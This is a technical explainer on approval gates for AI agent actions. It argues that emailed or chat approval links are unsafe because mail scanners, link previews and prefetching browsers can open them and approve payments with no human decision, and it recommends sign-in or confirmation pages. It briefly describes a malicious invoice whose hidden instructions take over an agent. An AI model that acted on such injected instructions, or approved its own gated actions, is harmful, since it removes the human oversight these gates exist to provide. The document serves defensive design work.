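# Why emailed and chat-based approval links for AI agent actions are unsafe, and what to use instead

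## What an approval link does and what it should prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by sending messages, editing records or paying bills. Developers often do not want an agent to take its riskier actions alone, so they add an approval gate, which holds an action until an authorised person, the approver, makes a decision. Approvers are rarely watching the agent while it works, so the software usually contacts them by email or in a workplace chat service such as Slack. Many systems put an approval link in that message, a URL that records a decision on the pending action as soon as the server receives a request for that URL.

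Developers like approval links because the approver needs no account on the agent's platform and can answer from a phone with one tap. But the server acts when it receives a request for the URL, and that request can look much the same whether it comes from the approver, a colleague who received the message by mistake, or a program that opens links automatically.

Suppose Dana is the finance manager of a company whose agent handles supplier invoices. The agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay the supplier $4,800. Dana gets an email that names the supplier and the amount, with Approve and Reject links.

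### From the agent's proposal to the payment

An agent acts by proposing a tool call, which is the name of a function and the arguments to run it with. Here the function makes a payment, and the arguments are the supplier's account and the sum of $4,800. If the developer has put the payment tool behind an approval gate, the platform holds the call until someone approves it. According to *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, from the documentation of the workflow automation platform n8n, the workflow pauses, Approve runs the tool with the input the AI specified, and Deny cancels the action. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls* lists purchases among the irreversible actions that suit this kind of review. When n8n released a preview of its own agents in September 2026, its *Changelog* advised users to require approval on any tool that writes to their systems.

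Dana may not read her email for hours, so the platform has to suspend the run without leaving a program running. According to n8n's *Wait*, the platform moves the run's data to a database and reloads it when the condition for resuming is met. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its servers, describes a gate that can hold a task for months. While the run is suspended, the server stores a pending request with an identifier to represent the proposed payment, and sends Dana the message.

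If the approver never answers, a time limit ends the wait. In workflow software from the search company Elastic, a similar approval step fails after 24 hours unless the developer sets another limit, according to the manual page *waitForApproval*. Cloudflare's sample expense workflow waits seven days and then raises an error so that a manager can take over.

If the server receives a request for one of the two links, it finds the pending approval, records the decision and resumes the run. After an approval, the payment goes out. In Elastic's design, a rejection completes the approval step successfully with the value `approved: false` and does not cancel the workflow. The developer has to add a condition that checks this value, or the run would pay the supplier even after Dana had refused.

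### The parts of the link

n8n offers this kind of gate through an operation called "Send and Wait for Response", which by default sends buttons that are ordinary links. Caruana, in *Human in the Loop*, a question on n8n's user forum, set out an early form of these links, with a server address, two identifiers and a decision. n8n has since added a signature. Dana's Approve link would break down like this:

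| Part | In Dana's Approve link | What the server uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The company's n8n server, followed by `/webhook-waiting/` | Directing the request to the runs that are waiting for an answer |
| Request identifier | The number of the run and the ID of the approval step | Finding the $4,800 payment |
| Decision | `approved=true` (the Reject link has `approved=false`) | Recording the answer |
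| Signature | A code that the server computed when it made the link | Detecting any alteration |

The early form shows why the signature matters. A reply to Caruana's question explained that the ID of the step stays the same until someone deletes the step, so only the run number changed from one payment to the next. A person who had kept an old Approve link could have tried other run numbers, and a person who had only the Reject link could have changed `false` to `true`. Later versions check the link before acting on it. In *Unable to approve SendAndWait responses*, lorvaill reported that the check failed on every genuine click, so the browser showed "Invalid token" and the workflow stayed suspended. This is inconvenient, but a payment should stay blocked when the check fails.

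Other products build the link from similar parts. Elastic's *Resume a workflow execution from an external link* describes a URL that contains the run's ID, the step's ID, a token that the software creates when the run pauses, and `approved=true`. Gupta's tutorial for developers, *Email as the Human-in-the-Loop for AI Agents*, uses the example of an agent preparing to email a dozen customers about a software bug. The server sends an approval email with two signed links, and the agent checks the server for a decision every three seconds. Preview documentation from the web-hosting company Vercel describes a tool that generates a unique URL and resumes the agent's run when a human visits it. However, the run resumes in response to a request for the URL, so the visitor might not be human.

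A message can also carry a link that only takes the approver to the page where they decide. In *Human-in-the-loop workflows* from New Relic, a monitoring company, the link opens the suspended run in the company's own product, where the approver must sign in and then approve or deny it.

### GET, POST and the meaning of "safe"

Browsers and servers communicate using HTTP, and every HTTP request names a method that indicates its purpose. MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a reference for web developers, explains that a GET request asks for a resource and should only retrieve data, while a POST request submits something to the server and often changes its state. Opening a link sends a GET request, and pressing the button on a payment form normally sends a POST request.

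The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110, classes some methods as "safe". A safe method is essentially read-only, meaning that whoever sends the request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server (Infusionsoft, *HTTP Methods*). The official list of methods, IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), marks GET as safe and POST as not safe.

"Safe" describes what a request means but does not restrict what a server can do, so a developer can write a server that pays an invoice whenever a GET arrives. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out that servers may log or count visits even when the method is safe. But other software relies on the convention that a GET should do no harm. Browsers fetch some pages before the user asks for them, and link scanners open the links in incoming mail.

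Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the Technical Architecture Group of the web standards body W3C, notes that a URL in an email can only be opened with a GET request. It also recommends that a GET request should have no side effects, and that a capability URL should grant access to a resource, not permission to act on it. An approval link ending in `approved=true` that takes effect when opened breaks both recommendations.

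Deployed products break them too. According to Elastic's documentation, a GET request to its approval URL resumes the run. In n8n's *fix* (March 2025), the server takes the decision from the `approved` part of the requested URL and returns a page for an action already recorded. The same change made the server ignore visitors that identify themselves as bots. n8n's current documentation mentions a "confirmation page" that opens in the browser, but doesn't state whether opening it already records the decision. The phrase can mislead, because Elastic's documentation uses it for a receipt for a decision the server has already recorded, whereas a confirmation page in the strict sense changes nothing until the reader presses a button on it.

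### Capability URLs and signed links

An approval link that works without a sign-in is a capability URL, which anyone who has it can use without proving who they are. Tennison gives the example of a password-reset link, which lets anyone who opens it before it expires change the password. Elsa Workflows' *Bookmark Resume Tokens*, the manual page for another workflow engine, calls the token in its approval links a "bearer capability" and warns developers to keep the full URL out of logs and support tickets.

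Anyone who has the URL can use it, so an outsider must not be able to guess it. One defence is a random token, a long string that the server generates unpredictably and stores with the pending request. Tennison recommends at least 120 bits of randomness, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁶ values. An attacker trying a billion values a second would need, on average, about 2 × 10¹⁹ years to guess a particular token.

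The other defence is a signed link, which carries a cryptographic code that reveals any alteration. Gupta's tutorial uses a standard method called HMAC-SHA256, which combines the contents of the link with a secret key known only to the server:

`signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, action ID + decision + expiry time)`

When a request comes in, the server recalculates the signature and compares it with the one in the link. Anyone who changes the decision or the expiry time would need a new matching signature, which they cannot produce without the key.

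Expiry times and single use also reduce the damage if a link leaks. An expiry time makes the link useless after a set period, 24 hours in Gupta's case. With single use, the server accepts one decision and ignores later attempts. Both help against old links found in an archive. They do less against someone who has the message while the request is still open. Tennison warns that an attacker might use an intercepted reset link within a 15-minute window if the target is valuable enough.

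All of these measures protect the link, but none of them identifies the person who opens it. A valid signature proves that the server made the link, and a click proves only that some person or program had it. n8n's *Approvals* says of its own signed links that "anyone who has the link can respond, and n8n can't tell who clicked". Gupta writes that "The signed URL is the authentication" and that a click proves the right to decide, but later in the same tutorial he concedes, more accurately, that the system is only as secure as the approver's inbox. Elastic tells customers not to use its public links for destructive or hard-to-reverse workflows, which would often include a $4,800 bank transfer.

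### What an approval should establish

If the supplier turns out to be fraudulent, the company will want to know what Dana's approval proves. It should prove five things, but a link without a sign-in can prove only some of them.

| Requirement | For the $4,800 payment | Can an unauthenticated link show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The right person | Dana made the decision | No. It shows only that the requester had the link |
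| A deliberate act | She meant to approve | No. Software can send the same GET request |
| This exact action | The payee and amount she approved are the ones the tool will use | Partly. The signature ties the link to a request identifier, and the server has to keep the details behind that identifier fixed |
| Once | One approval releases one payment | Partly. The server can accept a single decision, but it also has to prevent a repeated payment |
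| A record that shows it | The company can later prove who decided, on what and when | Partly. The server can log the decision and the time, but not who decided |

A signed link looks so specific that it is easy to overlook the requirement that it prove approval of an exact action. Gupta's signature covers an action ID, a decision and an expiry time. A similar signature on Dana's link would not cover the supplier's account number or the $4,800, so if a bug or an attacker changed the stored payment after the email went out, her link would still pass the check. Cloudflare's guide partly addresses this by advising developers to show approvers all the arguments of an action. For code that a model has written, Cloudflare's software also stores the pending method together with its arguments.

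Single-use links can also lock in a false approval. With n8n's links, the first decision stands, and anyone who clicks later sees a notice that no action is required. This is sensible if Dana clicks twice, but if something else opened the Approve link before she did, her click on Reject would change nothing. Accepting only one decision also doesn't guarantee only one payment, since a run that crashes and restarts might repeat the call. Cloudflare's runtime for model-written code handles restarts after an approval by replaying completed calls from a log and then executing the approved one.

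n8n's link buttons return only two values, `approved` and `respondedAt`, so the company would learn that an approval arrived at 10:42 but not where it came from. Adding a name field does not fix this unless the software fills it from a verified sign-in. Cloudflare's sample audit table requires an entry for who decided, but the Approve button in its sample interface always passes the word "admin", which is clearly a placeholder. Elastic's approval step also returns a `respondedBy` value, but its manual page does not explain what fills that field when the answer comes through a public link.

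### Email as a separate channel

Emailed approvals offer some protection because the message travels out-of-band, meaning over a different channel from the one in which the agent is working. If hidden instructions in a malicious invoice take over the agent's behaviour, the agent still cannot approve its own request unless it has access to Dana's mailbox or the links.

Security standards require more of an out-of-band channel than separation. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user possesses and controls, and that the service can address individually over an independent channel. The service generates a single-use secret, and the user carries it from one channel to the other, for instance by typing a code from a phone into a login page. The user must complete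 the process within ten minutes. Moving the secret ties the two channels together and shows that the person with the phone is the person logging in. Dana's Approve link has no equivalent step, because she has no session with the agent where she could type a code.

NIST's standard states that "Email SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication" and gives three reasons. A password alone may be enough to get into a mailbox, others may intercept a message in transit or on a mail server along the way, and an attacker may reroute it, for example by falsifying the records that direct internet traffic. The prohibition does not cover codes that confirm an email address or help a user recover an account, since NIST does not count those as authentication.

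The standard covers how people prove their identity to online services and does not mention approvals for AI agents. A company can therefore email Dana that a payment is waiting without violating it. The problem arises when the system treats a click in that email as proof that Dana clicked, which is how Gupta's tutorial uses the signed URL. The prohibition mentions email but not workplace chat, but a link posted to a Slack channel does not meet NIST's definition either, because a channel that several people can read is not a device under one person's control.

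Even perfect delivery would not prove who approved the action. Suppose the email reaches Dana's mailbox unread and unaltered, and two minutes later the server receives a request with a valid signature and `approved=true`. With a separate channel, the company knows where it sent the question, but not whether the answer came from Dana, an assistant who manages her inbox, or the software that checks her mail for viruses.

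## How email scanners and link previews trigger approvals

Many companies run software that opens the links in incoming mail, because the address alone often isn't enough to tell whether a page is malicious. When the software opens an approval link to inspect the page, it also approves the action. Chat services open links too, to show previews, and browsers sometimes load pages early so that they appear faster. This software is working as designed. It relies on the convention that a GET request changes nothing, which a server breaks if it pays an invoice in response to one.

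### From the mail system to Dana's inbox

Suppose Dana's company uses Microsoft email protected by Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's security service for business mail. At 10:41 the approval server sends the message about the $4,800 payment. Microsoft's step-by-step guide to Defender divides the filtering into four phases. In the first two, Defender checks whether the sending server has a bad reputation and whether it is allowed to send mail for the domain it uses, and neither check involves the links.

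In the third phase, Defender examines the content. Machine-learning models check the header, text and URLs for signs of phishing, and Defender blocks any message with a URL that Microsoft already knows to be malicious. To do this, Defender extracts the two URLs from Dana's message, but comparing them with a list sends nothing to the approval server.

If the message or one of its URLs looks suspicious, Defender moves on to "detonation", opening the URLs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no damage. The approval server receives its first request when the sandbox opens the Approve link. The server finds the pending payment and checks the signature, which is valid because the link is genuine. It then records an approval, and the agent pays the supplier.

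Dana's message might well look suspicious. Like many phishing emails, it asks for a quick decision about money. It also contains long URLs that can't be on any list of trusted addresses, because the server generated them a minute ago.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Safe Links, the part of Defender that handles links, scans URLs before delivery whether or not it rewrites them. Some of this scanning only compares URLs with known malicious addresses. But under the recommended settings, Safe Links also scans suspicious links in real time and holds the message until the scan has finished. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, describes the same hold in its design guidance, *Safe Links*. If the scanner opens the Approve link during the hold, the server records "Dana's" approval before the email reaches her inbox. Sending the request from an internal account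 may not avoid this, because Microsoft also recommends scanning internal email.

By default, Safe Links also rewrites each URL to lead first to a Microsoft server, at an address such as `nam01.safelinks.protection.outlook.com`. Rewriting only edits the message and sends no request to the approval server. Administrators can turn rewriting off, but the scan before delivery continues, so a scanner may already have opened a link that still has its original address.

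When Dana clicks a rewritten link, Microsoft's server checks the URL again and, if it finds nothing wrong, redirects her browser to the approval server, which receives the request the developer intended. If the URL has no established reputation, Defender also opens it in a sandbox in the background, so the approval server may receive a second request for the same link. Both requests match Dana's decision, so the duplicate does harm only if the server treats it as permission for another payment.

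Other scanners visit a link after the person clicks it but before the browser gets there, according to *Security Scanners consuming one time links*, a support page from The Plugin People for software that emails approval links. The scanner's request completes the approval and uses up the one-time token, so the person sees a warning that the token has "already been consumed". The company says the most common cause is Outlook's desktop program combined with link protection from the security firm Proofpoint. The recorded decision is correct, since the person did click, but Dana could easily take the warning to mean that the payment had failed and arrange it again.

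Cloudflare's *Click Here! (safely)* describes a filter that compares the domain of every link with a list of suspicious domains and rewrites only the links that match. A rewritten link opens in a browser that runs on Cloudflare's servers and displays the page to the user. Cloudflare's *Configure link actions* lists this as the default action for suspicious links. If this were the only feature in use, the approval server would receive no request until Dana clicked. The request would then come from one of Cloudflare's network addresses, so someone searching the log for a visit from Dana's office might wrongly conclude that a scanner had approved the payment.

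Whether a scanner opens the Approve link before Dana reads the message therefore depends on the security product, its settings and how suspicious the message looks. The agent's developer usually controls only the wording of the message, so a system that passes every test at the developer's company can fail at a customer's.

### Requests approved on arrival

Kwitny (2023) described this kind of failure in a Microsoft forum post of 14 July 2023, *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*. An organisation emailed its staff links for approving or rejecting workflow requests. A few days before the post, the system had started approving requests as soon as the emails arrived. Approve was the first link in the message and Reject was the second. When Kwitny swapped them, the system began rejecting requests on arrival instead.

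The swap is good evidence that software was opening the links. Careless approvers would not all start rejecting requests because two links had changed places, and a bug that treated every request as approved would not produce rejections. The result suggests that a program was opening links starting at the top of the message, but not which program. Kwitny then turned on IP logging, which records the network address behind each request, and reported that the log proved Defender was opening the links. The post does not include the log, so the only evidence that it was Defender is one administrator's reading of that log.

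Each link ended in `action=Approve&Key=` followed by a GUID, a long identifier that is practically impossible to guess. The links came from an older product in Microsoft's Dynamics range of business software, so Microsoft's scanner was apparently triggering Microsoft's own approval links. Another forum member, ExMSW4319, blamed URL detonation and criticised the design, arguing that if a scanner could click a link, so could anyone who guessed it: "You have no authorisation in your process." Kwitny replied that nobody could guess a GUID, but the scanner had the whole link from the message.

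Fixing the problem in the mail system weakened its phishing protection. ExMSW4319 warned that exempting the approval server's address from Safe Links might stop the rewriting but not the detonation. According to Microsoft's current documentation, though, Safe Links neither scans nor rewrites URLs on its "Do not rewrite" list while mail is in transit. Kwitny instead created a rule that let every message from the approval system's sending address skip the anti-phishing checks. The false decisions seemed to stop, but Kwitny acknowledged that an outsider who forged that address could now get a phishing email past Defender.

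Atlassian has recorded the same failure in Jira Service Management, its software for handling requests to IT and other departments. According to ticket JSDCLOUD-16698 (*Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks*), some customers' scanners open the links in the "Approval required" email, which approves or declines requests without human involvement. This happens when an administrator has chosen the setting "Approvers can use 'Approve' and 'Decline' buttons without being signed in".

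As a workaround, Atlassian offers two other settings. One keeps the buttons in the email but requires approvers to sign in before the buttons work. The other removes the buttons, so approvers have to open the request, sign in and decide there. Both should stop the false decisions because the server no longer accepts the link alone, and a scanner has no account to sign in with. The ticket also proposes a confirmation page, a CAPTCHA or an extra button after the first click, all of which would still let people approve without an account.

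Built, which makes staff management software, has had this problem with emailed requests for paid time off. According to its *Preventing Buttons from Being Auto-Clicked in Emailed PTO Requests*, some security programs "click" every link in an email, so a request can appear approved or denied before the manager has seen it. Built suggests that customers ask their IT department to trust all mail from Built's domain. If the department refuses, customers can turn on a setting that asks the manager to confirm with a second click.

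Nobody appears to have published how often scanners trigger approvals. Kwitny's report covers one organisation. Atlassian refers to "some customers", and its ticket had four votes and nine watchers. Built gives no figures. These accounts show that the failure happens in products from different companies, but they don't include enough data to calculate a rate.

Complaints would probably understate how often scanners trigger approvals, because a false approval can go unnoticed. Scanners also interfere with one-time links for logging in or confirming an email address, but there the user notices at once. YU Yang (2019), in *O365 URL Scan/Safe Links impact to one-time URL*, asked on Microsoft's forum whether its scanning affected such links, and a reply complained that the scanner followed the link before the user could. *Safelinks process*, a support post from the login provider Auth0, explains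 that the scanner's GET request uses up the link, so the user gets an error. A false approval may produce no error. If Dana would have approved the $4,800 anyway, she might see that the supplier had received the money and never learn that a program had made the decision.

### How the order of the links affects the outcome

Kwitny's scanner might have opened only the first link or, as Built describes, both. The effect on the payment also depends on whether the server keeps the first decision it receives or lets a later one replace it. The table below assumes that Approve comes before Reject, that the scanner opens links from top to bottom at 10:42, and that the company sends approved payments at 5 p.m., which leaves time to change a decision.

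| | Server keeps the first decision | Server keeps the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner opens the first link only | The $4,800 goes out, even if Dana clicks Reject. Log: approved at 10:42:05, any later click ignored | The $4,800 goes out unless Dana clicks Reject by 5 p.m. Log: approved at 10:42:05, followed by Dana's decision if she makes one |
| Scanner opens both links | The $4,800 goes out, even if Dana clicks Reject. Log: approved at 10:42:05, second response ignored at 10:42:06 | The $4,800 stays put unless Dana clicks Approve by 5 p.m. Log: approved at 10:42:05, changed to rejected at 10:42:06 |

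Kwitny's observations fit three of these four cases. They rule out the case in which the scanner opened both links and the server kept the last decision, because that system would have rejected requests while Approve was at the top and approved them after the swap.

Putting Reject first would prevent a false payment in three of the cases, and a false rejection usually does less harm than a false payment. In the two cases where the server keeps the first decision, however, Dana could no longer approve a genuine invoice. If the scanner opened both links and the server kept the last decision, putting Reject first would cause the payment unless Dana clicked Reject by 5 p.m. If a scanner opened both links at the same time, the outcome would depend on which request reached the server first.

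Many approval gates let the agent act before the end of the day. If the agent pays as soon as the server records an approval, a later rejection can replace that approval but can't stop the payment. If a scanner opened the Approve link and then the Reject link, the agent would pay the supplier $4,800, and the log would end with a rejection recorded one second after the approval.

No scanner is identified in any of these log entries. If the log holds only the decision and the time, as with n8n's link buttons, a scanner's approval would look just like a quick answer from Dana. An investigator could compare the time of the approval with the time the mail system delivered the message. An approval from before delivery cannot be a response to the email in her inbox, and a person is very unlikely to make two opposite decisions within a second. If an approval arrives five minutes after delivery, the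 times alone aren't enough to identify its source, and the investigator would need the network address of the request, as Kwitny did.

### Link previews in Slack, Teams and WhatsApp

Like email scanners, many chat apps open links automatically, fetching the page with a GET request to build a link preview. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), a test of popular chat apps by two researchers, found that the computer making the request varied by app. WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal used the sender's device, while Slack, Discord and Zoom used company servers. Two apps, which Mysk did not name, used the recipient's device and fetched the link as soon as the recipient saw the message.

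Mysk also showed that one message can cause several requests. When the researchers sent a link to a 2.6 GB file through Instagram, several of Facebook's servers began downloading it at once, and together they fetched about 24.7 GB. An approval server would have received a burst of requests for a single link. The results are from 2020 and the apps may have changed, but Slack and WhatsApp still document previews that work in broadly the same way.

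According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, its servers "must fetch every URL in a message" to find out what kind of content each one leads to. By default, Slack treats messages from apps and automated systems the same as messages from people. So if the agent's platform posts Dana's request in Slack, Slack will fetch both the Approve and Reject links within moments. If it fetches them in order, the result will match the bottom row of the table. Slack fetches a page before it decides whether to show a preview, so it may still have fetched the links in a message that has no preview.

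According to Slack's page about its robots, the program fetches as little of each page as it can. This doesn't protect Dana, because the server acts when the request arrives, however little of the page it sends back. Slack also reuses the result for about 30 minutes, so posting the same link again within that time should not cause another request. The program identifies itself as a Slack robot, so a server can ignore its requests, as n8n's bot check tries to do.

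Developers can prevent the fetch by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false when they post the message. Slack suggests turning previews off for messages from a language model, but its concern is that an attacker could use previews to leak data. The settings apply only to the message they are posted with. If Dana copied the Approve link into another channel to ask a colleague about the invoice, Slack would treat it as an ordinary link and fetch it.

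Microsoft's servers build the link previews in Teams, as Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) found. If no Teams app handles the link, Teams creates a preview of the website itself, according to Microsoft's developer blog. This can happen before anyone sends the message. Microsoft's *Link unfurling* says developers can check how their preview looks by pasting the link into the message box. *(Bing) MicrosoftPreview*, by DataDome, which sells bot protection, reports that Microsoft's preview program sends requests when someone types, pastes or receives a URL, and that these requests can use up one-time links. Safe Links also covers Teams, but it checks links there only when a user clicks them, so the preview request is likely to reach the approval server first.

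According to WhatsApp's *Link Previews* (updated May 2026), WhatsApp also sends a GET request to the linked page on the sender's behalf while the sender is still composing the message. Suppose Dana has doubts about the invoice and pastes the Approve link from her email into a WhatsApp chat with the purchasing manager to ask whether the supplier is genuine. WhatsApp requests the link to build the preview, and the server approves the payment before she has finished typing her question.

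Developers whose business software sends WhatsApp messages can choose whether to ask for a link preview. ChatArchitect's *Text messages* (2026), a copy of the documentation from WhatsApp's owner Meta, explains that only the first URL in the text gets one. If a platform asked for previews and put the Approve link first, it would therefore receive a request for that link but not for the Reject link, as in the top row of the table.

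### HEAD requests

Some link checks use HEAD, an HTTP method that asks for information about a page, such as its type and length, without the page itself. HEAD can test whether a link works with little data, and like GET, it should not change anything. But many web frameworks answer a HEAD request by running the developer's GET code and then discarding the page. A developer who has only considered GET may not realise that if this code records an approval, a HEAD request can record one too.

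*Dealing with HEAD requests*, a thread on the forum of the web development tool Wappler, describes how a HEAD request broke a system of emailed login links. Outlook's link protection sent the request to check the address. The server ran its normal code, accepted the login token and deleted it from the database. When the user's browser then sent its GET request, the token was gone. On an approval server, the same sequence would approve Dana's payment during the check, and when she opened the link she would see a notice that someone had already responded.

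The developer fixed the login links by making the server carry out its actions only for GET requests. An approval server needs at least this check, but this check stops only programs that send HEAD. Slack's and WhatsApp's preview programs send GET, and DataDome reports that Microsoft's uses both methods. A few email scanners may also submit forms. A June 2021 comment on *Do mail servers follow links in emails* suggested that a Microsoft product does this.

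### Pages that browsers load early

Browsers and their add-ons can also request a page before the user asks for it. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which fetched linked pages in advance to make browsing feel faster. Users of the online organiser Backpack soon reported that their pages were disappearing. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post by Backpack's developers, traced the losses to the accelerator, which was requesting the links on each page, including delete links. JavaScript prompts that asked "Are you sure you want to delete this?" did not help, because the accelerator ignored them and fetched the links anyway.

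Signing in didn't protect users either, because the accelerator worked alongside the user's own browser and could follow links that only a signed-in user would see. Email scanners and chat servers don't have this access, so Atlassian's sign-in settings should keep them out. But if Dana had been signed in and the server had still acted on a GET, the accelerator could have approved her payment despite a sign-in check.

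Web developers argued about who was to blame. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET and HEAD requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information. An earlier version, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, used the words "should never". Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the official definition of "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions when there is a good reason. David Heinemeier Hansson, commenting on the Backpack post, argued that many developers had considered a login a good enough reason, because until then only humans had got past one. Others replied that a website that deletes data on a GET is broken.

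Another commenter, Mark Rowe, quoted a passage from the standard about the side effects a server may produce in response to a GET. According to the passage, the user did not request these side effects and "cannot be held accountable for them". A company asks for Dana's approval so that someone is accountable for the payment. If the server treats a GET as her approval, then by the standard's reasoning she is not accountable for it.

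Bicking wrote on his blog that a later version of the accelerator no longer seemed to fetch links containing a question mark, which often marks the part of a URL that carries instructions such as `approved=true`. Labnol's *Google Chrome Gets a Web Accelerator* reports that Google stopped developing the program in early 2008 and later built some of its functions into Chrome.

Current browsers are more cautious. They can prefetch a page (download it early) or prerender it (also prepare it for display in the background). WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard, allows browsers to do this on their own initiative, for instance while someone is typing in the address bar. Websites can also request it with "speculation rules", a list of pages to load early. According to dri.es' *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching*, browsers acting on their own fetch only pages that the user is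 very likely to open, not arbitrary links. The post gives the example of a `/logout` link, which would sign the visitor out if prefetched.

Dana's browser is therefore less likely than her company's mail scanner to trigger the Approve link in her email. The browser becomes a greater risk if the company also lists pending approvals on a web page, with an Approve link beside each one. According to Google's *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites*, plugins, libraries and hosting platforms may add speculation rules for the developer. These rules can also prefetch pages on other websites, according to MDN's *Speculation Rules API*. If such a rule covered the Approve links, Dana's browser might request one when she moved her pointer over it, and the server would pay the supplier while she was still reading the invoice.

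## Bot filters, confirmation pages and why they only partly help

The quickest fix for a server that acts on GET requests is to ignore automated requests. This keeps the approval link unchanged and adds no steps for Dana. But the server has to distinguish people from software using only what arrives with each request, and vendors have good reason to make their security scanners look like people.

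### Filtering by user agent

Most web requests carry a User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the program making the request, such as a version of Firefox on Windows. The n8n change *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit* (11 March 2025) passes this line to isbot, an open-source library that recognises the names of known bots. If isbot finds a match, the server returns an empty page and the workflow keeps waiting.

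This should stop Slack's preview program, which identifies itself as a robot. But a program can put any text in the header. A phishing site could show a harmless page to any visitor that identifies itself as a scanner, so security companies have a reason to make their scanners look like ordinary browsers. If a scanner opens Dana's Approve link with a header copied from Chrome, isbot finds no match and the server approves the $4,800.

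n8n's automated test for the change doesn't cover this case. It sends a request with the header of Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine, and checks that the server ignores it. Googlebot visits public web pages and would not normally come across a link in Dana's email.

If isbot doesn't flag a visitor as a bot, the server treats that visitor as the approver, so a new scanner can approve payments until someone adds it to the library. The opposite error is less dangerous, because if isbot flagged Dana's browser as a bot, she would get a blank page with no explanation and the payment would stay on hold.

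Aurélien (2026), in *Magic Link token automatically consumed*, described a visitor that this kind of filter would probably miss. About nine times out of ten, an app's emailed login links had already stopped working when Aurélien tried them. The log showed Aurélien's own successful logins as Chrome on an iPhone or iPad in France, but the visits that had used up the links as Firefox on Windows in Finland. The report doesn't establish that the visitor was a scanner, but if it was, "Firefox on Windows" would not have identified it as one.

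### Filtering by IP address and timing

A server can also check a request's IP address. In September 2025, Kotowska asked on Microsoft's Q&A forum about clicks on a malicious link that no user seemed to have made. A moderator replied that clicks from Microsoft's own IP addresses were likely to come from automated services. A developer could therefore list Microsoft's addresses and ignore approvals from them.

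The list would need to cover every security product that any customer uses and be updated whenever a provider changed its addresses. It could also block real approvers. If Dana opened the link in Cloudflare's remote browser, a server that ignored requests from Cloudflare's addresses would ignore hers too.

Another option is to ignore early clicks, since scanners that check mail before delivery open the links before the approver can. If the server sent Dana's email at 10:41 and ignored all requests until 10:44, a scan at 10:42 would not approve the payment. But if Dana clicked Approve at 10:43, the server would ignore her click too, and she would think she had approved the payment unless the page explained that she hadn't.

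The delay doesn't stop software that opens the link later. If Dana forwarded the email that afternoon, the recipient's mail scanner might open the link hours after the delay had ended, and WhatsApp would request it whenever she pasted it into a chat. A longer delay would catch more of these visits but also hold up genuine approvals for longer.

Suped, which sells email tools, says that trying to identify every Defender visit by user agent, IP address or timing is "the wrong fix". In a guide updated on 5 October 2026, it argues that these signals change and that scanners are hard to tell from real users at the moment of the click. The guide is about accidental unsubscribes, where failing to detect a scanner loses the sender a subscriber, but the same failure on Dana's server would release a payment.

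### Exempting approval emails from scanning

An administrator can also stop the scanner from opening the links. In the 2023 Defender case, an administrator exempted all mail from the approval system's address, which left a gap that anyone could exploit by forging that address. The replies to Kwitny help to explain why the exemption was so broad. Safe Links policies apply to recipients, not senders, so turning off scanning for the approvers would also have removed their protection against links from everyone else.

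Exempting only the links' web address was also difficult. Kwitny's approval links led to a private subdomain of `servicebus.windows.net`, a domain that Microsoft's cloud customers share. Exempting the whole domain would have covered links to other customers' subdomains, and the person replying wasn't sure Defender could exempt the private subdomain alone.

The exemption can work where an administrator can limit it to a trusted address. Maksym reported in *Safelink process with Microsoft outlook* that links for unblocking user accounts had been used up before anyone opened them, and that adding an exemption to Safe Links fixed this. But each customer has to add its own exemption, and an exemption in the mail system doesn't affect previews in chat apps.

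Emails from AI agents are poor candidates for an exemption because they may quote material from outside the company. Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains a phishing link, and the agent copies the link into its summary for Dana. Exempting the sender from scanning would let that link reach her unchecked. The administrator could require a valid DKIM signature, a cryptographic code that ties a message to the domain it came from, which would make the sender's address harder to forge. The copied link would still get through, because the approval system really did send the message.

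### Confirmation pages

A more reliable repair is to make the link open a confirmation page, so that the GET request only displays the payment and the server waits for a POST before it records a decision. The form on Dana's page might look like this:

```html
<form method="post" action="/decision">
  <p>Pay this supplier $4,800?</p>
  <input type="hidden" name="token" value="(token from the link)">
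  <button name="decision" value="approve">Approve</button>
  <button name="decision" value="reject">Reject</button>
</form>
```

At 10:42 the mail scanner opens the link and receives this page. It can check the page for phishing, and the payment stays on hold. When Dana opens the same link at 10:50, she gets the same page because the scanner's visit didn't use up the link. She presses Approve, her browser sends the POST, and the server records her decision.

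A confirmation page is safer than a bot filter because the server doesn't need to recognise the scanner. Fetching the page doesn't approve the payment, whether the request comes from a link preview, a prefetching browser or an unknown scanner. HEAD requests are also harmless because the code that answers a GET no longer records anything.

In *How to Safely Trigger API Calls from an Email Link*, West describes using this repair after a failure much like Kwitny's. Some time after he deployed signed Approve and Reject links, requests started being approved without anyone clicking. He blamed email services and security gateways that fetched the links to check for malware. He moved the action from GET to POST and added a confirmation page, and he says this has defeated every link prefetcher he has encountered. This is one developer's experience, and his post includes no logs or counts.

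West's sample page shows "Approve request" followed by an identifier such as `req_abc123`. This is enough to stop a scanner, but Dana couldn't tell which supplier the agent would pay. The page should display the payee and amount from the stored request, so that Dana has a second chance to notice a mistake before approving.

*Build scanner-safe double opt-in*, a tutorial on confirming newsletter subscriptions, describes the server in more detail. The link must contain the token so that the server can build the page, but the form returns it in the POST body, which keeps it out of one more log of requested URLs. The page loads no analytics, images or fonts from other companies, and the server tells browsers not to store the page or pass its address to other sites.

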